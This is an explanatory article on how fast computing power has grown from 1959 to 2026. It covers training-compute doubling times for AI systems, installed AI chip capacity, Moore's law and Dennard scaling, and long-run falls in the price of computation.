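# How fast the world's computing power has grown: measured doubling times from 1959 to 2026

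## What counts as computing power, and how growth is measured

Computing power is the amount of calculation that computers can carry out in a given time. The two familiar figures for its growth cover only the training of individual AI systems, not all the world's computers. Training is the process that adjusts a system's internal numbers until it does its task well. The amount of calculation used to train a system doubled about every 20 months from 1959 to 2010, and has doubled about every six months since. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) derived these rates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* from estimates for 123 milestone systems.

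A training run can grow while the world's stock of machines stays the same, because a company can put more of its existing chips on one job or run them for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, attributes most of the growth in training computation since 2010 to increased spending, and some to better hardware. Popular accounts can also confuse training computation with performance. Discover magazine, for example, reported the six-month figure as the time it took for the performance of AI systems to double. The growth of world capacity has to be measured separately, from inventories of devices, sales records and rankings of supercomputers.

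### Four quantities

Suppose a school has 100 laptops, each able to perform 100 billion operations a second. The school's installed capacity is the combined speed of all its working laptops at full speed, or 10 trillion operations a second. If it bought 20 of the laptops this year, its additions for the year are 2 trillion operations a second. The laptops are closed or idle most of the time, so the capacity in use is a small fraction of the 10 trillion.

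Now suppose a class uses ten of the laptops for an hour to render an animated film. The job takes 3,600 trillion operations. This number measures an amount of work rather than operations per second, and a single laptop could finish the same job in ten hours. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI system, also measures an amount of work.

Installed capacity and annual additions to it can grow at different rates in the same year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or the combined peak speed of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The total tripled during 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. About 13.3 million H100-equivalents were therefore added in 2025, on top of 6.7 million from earlier years. Additions in 2024 were then about 4.9 million,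 which leaves 1.7 million at the end of 2023. The total had nearly quadrupled in 2024, so its growth was slowing towards that of additions. If additions kept growing by a constant factor each year, the total would eventually grow by that factor too.

Old machines also drop out of the installed total, which matters less when growth is fast. When a stock triples every year, the last two years' purchases make up eight-ninths of it, so scrapping everything older would change the total little. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, makes no explicit deduction for retired chips. When a stock grows by 41% a year, the last two years' purchases make up only half of it, so a researcher has to know how long people keep their computers.

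Actual use is harder to measure than either. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimated that people used between 6% and 9% of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers over the two decades to 2007. These computers range from pocket calculators, phones and games consoles to servers and supercomputers. They multiplied installed capacity by the share of the day for which users interact with the machine. This method counts a laptop displaying an email as fully used, so the share of processing capacity actually in use was probably lower.

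A low rate of use affects measured growth less than a changing rate does. Even if the rate had risen steadily from 6% to 9% over 21 years, capacity in use would have grown only about 2% a year faster than installed capacity. As far as hours of use can show, installed capacity was therefore a reasonable guide to how fast computing grew in those years, though a poor guide to how much computing people did.

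For AI chips, there is also a gap between sales and use, because chips must be installed in a data centre before they can run. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents counts chips sold. About 16 million of these were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay lowers operating capacity but does not change a steady growth rate.

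### Units of speed and the basic sum

The older measure of a computer's speed is instructions per second, usually counted in millions (MIPS). An instruction is one step of a program, such as moving a number from one place to another, comparing two numbers or adding them. MIPS suits word processing and databases, and any computer can be rated this way. Its weakness is that an instruction may be a trivial step on one machine and a whole series of multiplications on another.

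Scientific computing and AI consist largely of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. The amount of this work is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10<sup>15</sup>, and an exaFLOP/s is 10<sup>18</sup>.

A chip's FLOP/s rating depends on how many bits represent each number. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, the largest value is 65,504, and the next value above 1 is 1 + 1/1024. Neural networks work well with such coarse numbers. According to Epoch AI, peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, so a chip's rating at 8 bits is roughly twice its rating at 16. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI's chip totals use 8-bit, so the two can't be added directly.

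Once the unit is settled, almost every estimate of capacity rests on one sum, which Hilbert and López set out:

capacity = the sum, over all types of device, of (number of devices × performance per device)

The number of chips can be a poor measure of computing power because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold about 260,000 H100s and Google received about 249,000 of its own TPU v5e chips. A TPU v5e has about a fifth of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the Google chips added only about 49,000 H100-equivalents. The later TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

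When nobody has counted the devices, researchers can estimate computing power from spending. Hilbert and López describe this method, which other researchers had applied to company servers. It multiplies the dollars spent on each kind of machine by its performance per dollar, meaning the operations per second that one dollar buys, and adds the results.

Any error in the performance figure carries over into both versions. Manufacturers specify a chip's peak speed, but in use the chip may run well below it, for instance while it waits for data from memory. The size of this shortfall can also change over time. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that world capacity had grown 2.6× in a year when measured in peak 8-bit operations, and 4.6× when measured by an index of capacity for running AI agents, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips. Both calculations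 covered the same chips, so the difference comes entirely from how performance was defined.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Some researchers report growth as a percentage, others as a factor and others as a doubling time. Growth of 41% a year is a factor of 1.41. Growth of 2.5× a year means that the quantity ends each year at 2.5 times its level a year earlier, an increase of 150%. After *t* years at an annual factor *g*, a quantity has grown by *g<sup>t</sup>*. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives ln 2 / ln *g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so:

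doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor)

| Annual growth | Growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.41 | 24 months | about 31-fold |
| 58% | 1.58 | about 18 months | about 97-fold |
| 130% | 2.3 | 10 months | about 4,100-fold |
| 150% | 2.5 | about 9 months | about 9,500-fold |
| 230% | 3.3 | 7 months | about 153,000-fold |

A doubling time of 20 months means growth of about 52% a year, and one of six months means a fourfold increase each year. Small differences between short doubling times matter more than they seem to. Over a decade, a series that doubles every nine months grows more than twice as much as one that doubles every ten months.

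The 24-month row is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. World capacity can grow faster than chips improve because growth in spending multiplies the effect of better chips. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI has been growing by about 70% a year and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2× a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months. A speed-up in world capacity may therefore come entirely from higher spending.

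### Fitting a trend line

Measurements scatter, so researchers seldom calculate a growth rate from only two points. They plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same height, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means faster growth. Researchers find the straight line that best fits the points and convert its slope into a doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues express the slope in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. A slope of 0.6 means that the quantity grows by a factor of about 4 each year, doubling every six months.

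To estimate how much chance might have affected the line's slope, they repeated the fit 1,000 times on random resamplings of their data. They also multiplied each estimate of training compute by a random number between one half and two, because the estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval.

When there are few data points, the interval can be so wide that the central figure is nearly useless. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking, so we cannot tell from these data whether training compute for games was growing. For 25 image-recognition systems, the doubling time was 6.0 months, with a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 7.4 months.

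More data narrow the interval even when the points scatter widely. Epoch AI's fit to 428 AI models published since 2010 gives growth of 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although the line accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithms. The interval covers only uncertainty due to chance, assuming that the chosen models are the right ones and that growth was constant throughout. As a further check, Epoch AI refit the line to different selections of models and found growth of between 4× and 5× a year each time.

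The choice of period can matter as much as the number of points. A single line through a series that changed pace gives an average rate, which may not match the actual rate in any year. For example, the AI chip capacity sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, as Epoch AI reports, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Measuring from 2024 gives a doubling time of nine months. Starting a year earlier and compounding one year at 6× with two at 2.5× gives an average of about 3.3× a year and a doubling time of seven months.

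Epoch AI has also published a growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022 for the total capacity of AI chips. This is compatible with its 2.5× rate, which describes quarterly additions from a later starting point. Neither rate can be compared with a figure for training compute until the quantity and period are clear.

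## The 1959–2010 figure and the break in 2010: computation used to train AI systems

The common claim that training compute doubled every 20 months from 1959 to 2010 combines figures from two studies. The 1959 start date comes from OpenAI, and the 20-month doubling time comes from Sevilla and colleagues, whose data begin in 1952. Both groups found much faster growth afterwards, but they disagreed about how fast it was and when it began.

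### The sources of the figures

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez collected 15 systems for OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The earliest was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that the AI company DeepMind presented in late 2017. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. A two-year doubling time would have given a sevenfold increase. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their trend describes the most compute-intensive published work rather than ordinary research.

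In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues extended the series backwards with ten older papers. Their addendum starts with the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959, and gives a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. Many of the older papers lack details of the computers involved, so for these OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, compared with a factor of two or three for the later systems. Sastry and colleagues also remarked that booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend, but ten rough estimates spread over five decades would probably not show such an effect.

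Sevilla and colleagues give their early period as 1952 to 2010, but Discover reported it as "between 1959 and 2010". The magazine may have taken the date from OpenAI's addendum, which Sevilla and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. The rate is based on only 19 systems, which matters more than the wrong starting year.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers often don't report training compute, so researchers estimate it. They either count the operations training required or multiply the speed of the hardware by the running time. Amodei and Hernandez used both methods for AlexNet.

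To count the operations, they started with a single image. One pass of an image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each consisting of a multiplication and an addition, which makes 1.5 billion operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's internal numbers and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Each image therefore costs three times 1.5 billion operations. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times:

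1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

For the hardware estimate, they used the developers' statement that training took five to six days on two graphics chips. Each chip had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that it achieved a third of this in practice. Five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds:

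2 chips × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

The methods don't always agree this closely. For Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 networks, the hardware estimate was about 40% higher than the count. The weak point of the hardware estimate is the assumed share of peak speed, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts at 30% to 50% for large training runs, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

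Researchers know neither the design nor the hardware of many recent commercial models. In these cases, Epoch AI can estimate training compute by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. It gives each estimate a confidence rating, which corresponds to an error of up to 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) is in the least certain group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. If compute doubles every six months, a 31-fold error equals about two and a half years of growth. Such errors have little effect on a trend over several decades, but they can hide a change in the growth rate in the last year or two.

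Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, although developers often train a system several times to find the best settings. Epoch AI and OpenAI do not adjust for number format, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Because chips run faster with fewer bits, a complete switch from 32 bits to 8 would add about two doublings to measured training compute.

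### Growth before and after 2010

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to three groups of systems:

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

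On the line for 1952–2010, training compute rises from about 30,000 FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, or almost 33 doublings in 58 years.

The usual figure of 20 months is rounded. Sevilla and colleagues give roughly 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion, while their main fit gives 21.3. A line through the 26 systems up to 2011 has a doubling time of 19.6 months, which may be where the 20 comes from. None of their fits gives 18. All of these values lie well within the interval, as does the two-year pace of Moore's law. Over 58 years, though, doubling every 18 months gives about 64 times as much growth as doubling every 21.3 months.

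Large-scale systems are those that used far more compute than other systems of about the same date. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2015, and later ones include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye. They then looked for a numerical cut-off to reproduce that selection and settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute of systems of similar date, on a logarithmic scale.

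### How firm the break is

The change of pace is far too large to result from the small early sample or from tenfold errors in the old estimates. Even if training compute had doubled every 17 months in the early period, the fast end of the interval, another 12 years at that rate would have raised it only about 350-fold. On the fitted line for regular-scale systems, it rose about 50-million-fold between 2010 and 2022.

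The date of the break is less clear. If the modern period starts in 2012 instead of 2010, the doubling time for all systems is 5.7 months rather than 5.6. The break therefore still appears with the later start, but the data don't show which year is right. Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump at either date and chose 2010 on historical grounds. By then researchers were training large models on GPUs, chips designed for graphics that do many calculations at once. Neural networks with many layers were also beginning to beat other methods at reading handwritten digits, and speech researchers were turning to them. OpenAI put the break in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

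Growth may also have sped up gradually, a possibility raised in 2024 by Epoch AI, which has continued the series begun by Sevilla and colleagues. Epoch AI tested a curve with a growth rate that kept rising on systems from 2010 to May 2024 and found that it fit the data no clearly better than a steady exponential trend. But the test left out the decades before 2010, which matter most for telling a sharp break from a gradual change.

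The choice of "milestone" systems could distort the comparison. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet one further condition, such as having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new for these criteria to work well, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement. Their list favours large systems, recent systems and published research. They expect that a bigger sample with more obscure papers would slightly lengthen the early doubling time and shorten the recent one, which would make the break sharper.

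The break also appears when Sevilla and colleagues consider only systems that used more compute than any before them. For these, compute doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. The samples are tiny, with ten systems in the early period and seven in the later one, but the intervals for the two doubling times don't overlap.

The modern rate has since held up in a larger sample. By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates as in 2022, and it found that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.9 months. The early rate is still based on the 19 systems in the 2022 dataset and the ten papers in OpenAI's addendum, two sets that probably overlap.

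The break also appears when large-scale and regular-scale systems are combined. A single line fitted to all 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, the same as for the regular-scale systems alone.

After 2010, the main change was in how much hardware researchers used for one job. OpenAI attributes its trend primarily to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It estimates that AlexNet ran on two chips for five or six days, and Neural Architecture Search on 800 chips for 28 days. Training compute rose about 5,400-fold in the four years between them, with 400 times as many chips running for five times as long, each 2.7 times as fast.

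According to *On AI and Compute*, the researcher Ryan Carey similarly pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in OpenAI's chosen projects. The use of more chips has probably remained the main cause of growth in training compute since 2018, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports for the largest models.

### One later trend or two

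The case for a separate large-scale trend is much weaker than the case for the break. Sevilla and colleagues tried lower cut-offs, which raised the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 26 and then 32. The doubling time lengthened only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The rate therefore doesn't depend much on the cut-off, but the test assumes that there are two groups.

Spending provides some independent support. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Companies may have been willing to spend more on a few flagship projects than ordinary research could afford. The slower growth within the large-scale group could then reflect limited budgets, the chip shortage of 2020–2022 or the difficulty of running so many chips together. It could also be noise, because the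 group contains so few systems.

The two trends were meant to explain why earlier researchers had reached such different results. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) argued that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. An experiment on the old trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

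Sevilla and colleagues answered that both earlier analyses had mixed the two groups. OpenAI's series began with modest systems and ended with AlphaGo Zero, so growth looked very steep. Lyzhov's series started near AlphaGo Zero, and growth from there looked almost flat.

They also refitted their own data to the years that OpenAI had covered. The 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. For the 62 systems from AlphaZero to early 2022, it was 4.5 months. A single line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, longer than for either part. This is possible because the line up to AlphaZero ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, while the one after it starts some 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Dividing the series just after a group of exceptionally large systems makes both parts look steep.

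A later revision undermines much of this argument. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lyzhov's comparison had GPT-3 using only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In its 2025 list of notable models, Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a ratio of almost 500. The two ratios may differ because of AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. Epoch AI notes that most of the model's compute went into playing these games to produce training data, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to count this as training.

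With the lower figure, OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shrinks to about 1,400-fold. The stall also disappears, because the largest pre-2018 system on the 2025 list is then GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much, or between five and six doublings.

Growth does seem to have slowed, though. The largest amount of compute used to train a system doubled about every 3.5 months between AlexNet and GNMT, and about every eight months between GNMT and GPT-3. These are rough calculations from pairs of systems, and the compute estimate for GNMT is doubtful. OpenAI's estimate is close to Epoch AI's, but OpenAI had to scale up its calculation about 30-fold to allow for the larger dataset used for Google's production version.

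### Growth up to 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI replaced its definition of frontier models with a simpler one that is less sensitive to outliers. Under the new definition, a model counts if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Training compute for these models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×.

A line with a slowdown around 2018 fits the frontier data better. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of growth after the slowdown is 4.2× a year, excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3×. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters.

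The training compute of language models grew faster for a time because it started from a lower level. It rose 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind.

The later estimates are all fairly close together:

| Systems | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
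|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) also gives the 4.1× rate. This matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate but isn't independent confirmation, because several of the paper's authors work at Epoch AI. For notable models up to September 2025, Epoch AI gives 4.7× in its results but 4.4× in the headline to the same analysis.

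Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has the newest figure. It estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or a doubling time between 4.6 and 6 months. Comparing two individual models gives a similar rate of 4.2× a year. Training used 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

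Recent growth is harder to measure because new models don't always use more compute than old ones. According to the news site Transformer, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a large body of text.

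Most figures for 2026 are guesses by outsiders. The forecast *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest current models at about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026. The forecast's figure is roughly half that, but a factor of two is well within the error for models whose developers disclose so little.

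## Moore's law and the speed and price of computers

Training compute can grow because a company uses more chips or because each chip does more. Moore's law is the best-known measure of progress in chips, but it describes how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) fit on a chip, not how fast a computer runs. Studies of the speed and price of computers measure computing power more directly. They also supply most of the evidence for the decades before 1986, which no worldwide inventory covers.

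### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the average cost per component because the chip's cost is divided among more of them. But complex chips are more likely to be faulty, so beyond some point adding more components raises the average cost.

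In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the trend line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Starting from a single transistor in 1959, sixteen yearly doublings give 65,536 in 1975.

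Ten years later the line still fitted. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, now looked at the most complex chips on the market rather than the cheapest per component, and split their growth since 1959 into three causes:

| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase in components per chip |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold |
| Finer lines and spacing | about 32-fold |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100-fold |
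| All three together | about 65,000-fold |

Design had contributed the most but had the least room left for improvement. Early chips had devoted much of their surface to insulation and wiring, but by 1975 the components in the best memory chips were packed almost as tightly as possible. Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures make this plausible, because larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months.

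The two-year forecast was close. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) shows that transistor counts in microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006.

### Transistors, density, speed and price

Writers often call the number of transistors on a chip its density. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* does so, and some accounts of the 1965 article replace components per chip with transistors per square inch. In Moore's 1975 figures, the two measures grew at different rates. The number of components per chip doubled every 12 months, but chips had also become 20 times larger, so density rose only about 3,200-fold, doubling every 16 or 17 months.

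Live Science's *Science history* mentions a chip with 4 trillion transistors, unveiled in 2024. This chip, Cerebras's WSE-3, takes up most of a silicon wafer, whereas manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens or hundreds of chips. Much of its transistor count therefore comes from its area, so the count is a poor guide to recent progress in transistor density.

People often quote Moore's law as a doubling of computing performance every 18 months. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said this, although that rate describes personal computers well up to 2009. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) writes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that Moore forecast an 18-month doubling time when he revisited the trend, but Moore's 1975 paper gives two years.

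Intel's *Press Kit* describes Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip's price stays the same while its transistors double, each transistor costs half as much. The price of a calculation can fall faster or slower than that, depending on how much computation the transistors do.

### Why smaller transistors made faster computers

For several decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and they produced no more heat per unit of chip area. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly:

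power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Capacitance is the amount of electric charge a circuit stores per volt. If engineers shrink every dimension and lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor and each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. The power each transistor uses then falls by 1.4 × 1.4² ÷ 1.4, or about a factor of two. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip uses the same power as before but can perform about 2.8 times as many switching operations a second.

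This relationship is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

A processor works in time with a clock, and a higher switching frequency allows a faster clock. Nordhaus gives the link between clock speed and instructions per second:

MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 1 million)

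A processor with a clock rate of 3 billion cycles a second that averages 1.5 cycles per instruction runs at 2,000 MIPS. Designers can raise this speed by making the clock faster or by using extra transistors to reduce the average number of cycles per instruction.

The median clock rate of the machines in Nordhaus's data rose about 320-fold, from 5.6 million cycles a second in the 1970s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. His broader measure of computing power rose about 11,000-fold over the same period, so faster clocks account for only part of the gain. Most of the remaining 35-fold increase probably came from processors that did more in each cycle, although Nordhaus also changed his measure of performance over these years.

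Dennard scaling ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank. At very low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely, and current leaks through it. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors in the same area doubles the heat. Even at the old clock speed, the heat would rise by about 40%.

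Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and report that clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000. The dates can differ because the scaling broke down gradually. Transistors kept shrinking, but smaller transistors no longer brought an automatic gain in speed.

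### From one fast processor to many

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores can complete twice as many independent tasks as one in the same time, but they don't finish a single task sooner unless a programmer can divide it between them. Measured progress since the mid-2000s therefore depends on whether researchers time one task or count how many tasks a machine completes.

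Coyle and Hampton did both. They used results from SPEC, an industry body that times computers on real programs, such as compilers, chess players and simulations of fluids. Its "speed" score reflects the time needed for one task. Its "rate" score measures throughput, the amount of work done when the computer runs many copies of a program at once. Each score has a version for whole numbers and one for floating-point arithmetic. Their fitted growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

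| Measure | 1998–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, whole numbers | 29 months | 52 months | 95 months |
| One task, floating point | 27 months | 38 months | 62 months |
| Throughput, whole numbers | 30 months | 24 months | 46 months |
| Throughput, floating point | 42 months | 25 months | 47 months |

Before 2005, the speed at which a computer could run a single task doubled about every two and a half years. After 2015, doubling took almost eight years for integer tasks. Throughput grew faster from 2005 to 2015 than it had before, at about the pace of Moore's law, and slowed only after 2015. Throughput is more relevant than single-task speed for measuring installed capacity.

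The SPEC results mostly come from powerful servers, so they may not describe the average laptop or phone. Some of the growth in throughput may also reflect tests of machines with more chips, although Coyle and Hampton removed outliers, which often had hundreds of chips. SPEC has also replaced its test programs several times, so Coyle and Hampton linked the old and new scores using computers tested on both versions. One Cisco server, for example, scored 9.86 on a 2017 test and 83 on its 2006 equivalent, so they multiplied all the 2017 scores by 83/9.86. This assumes that the ratio would be the same for every other computer. An error in the link would shift all the later scores, but the change in single-task speed after 2005 is probably too large to be explained this way.

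GPUs take the same approach much further, with many simple processing units on one chip. They suit graphics and neural networks, which apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. They do little to speed up a job whose steps must run one after another.

### The price of computation since 1850

Nordhaus wanted a measure covering everything from clerks with pencils to modern computers. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of manual calculation, meaning a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He then collected price and performance data for 253 devices.

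Nordhaus had to use different tasks to measure machines from different periods. For early adding machines, he used the time needed for an addition. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also accounts for memory, number length, and input and output time. For later machines, he used standard test programs. To find the cost of a calculation, he spread each machine's price over its life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs.

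Nordhaus tested the chained index because linking different measures over 150 years could accumulate large errors. A colleague had a Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person according to a formula based on the times for these operations, and 410 billion times as fast according to the chained index. The 15% difference is very small compared with the total increase, though the test covers only simple arithmetic.

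Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. Almost all of the fall came after the mid-1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which look different from ordinary percentages when change is fast. Converted to ordinary annual falls, his rates are:

| Period | Annual fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
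|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

Prices were falling quickly well before Moore's article, when computers ran on vacuum tubes and then on separate transistors. Progress also sped up sharply around 1985, without any matching change in Moore's law. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when the preceding slowdown began or what caused it.

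Growth in the speed of individual machines slowed similarly. The median computer in the data was 25 times as fast in the 1970s as in the 1960s, but the median computer of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s and had half as much fast memory. This is probably because small personal computers had joined the large machines that made up the earlier data. Total capacity can therefore grow rapidly while average speed falls, if people buy far more of the slower machines.

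The choice of test program also affects the measured growth rate. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose about 490-fold on Nordhaus's index, but only about 180-fold on WorldBench, a test of everyday office programs. It doubled every 13 months on the first measure and every 16 months on the second, both much faster than Moore's law.

Official statistics showed a slower fall in price. The US government's index for computers and related equipment fell by about 17% a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 40% a year from 1969 to 2005. One reason is that the official index followed the prices of components rather than performance. Another is that the rest of a computer, such as the disk, the case and the software, probably didn't become cheaper as fast as calculation did. In late 2005, the rest accounted for $591 of the $809 price of a Dell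 computer, and the Intel processor for $218.

Coyle and Hampton extended the price series, using processors instead of complete computers. They matched SPEC scores to prices from component databases and archived web pages. On average across the four scores, the cost of computation fell by 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and 3% in 2015–2022.

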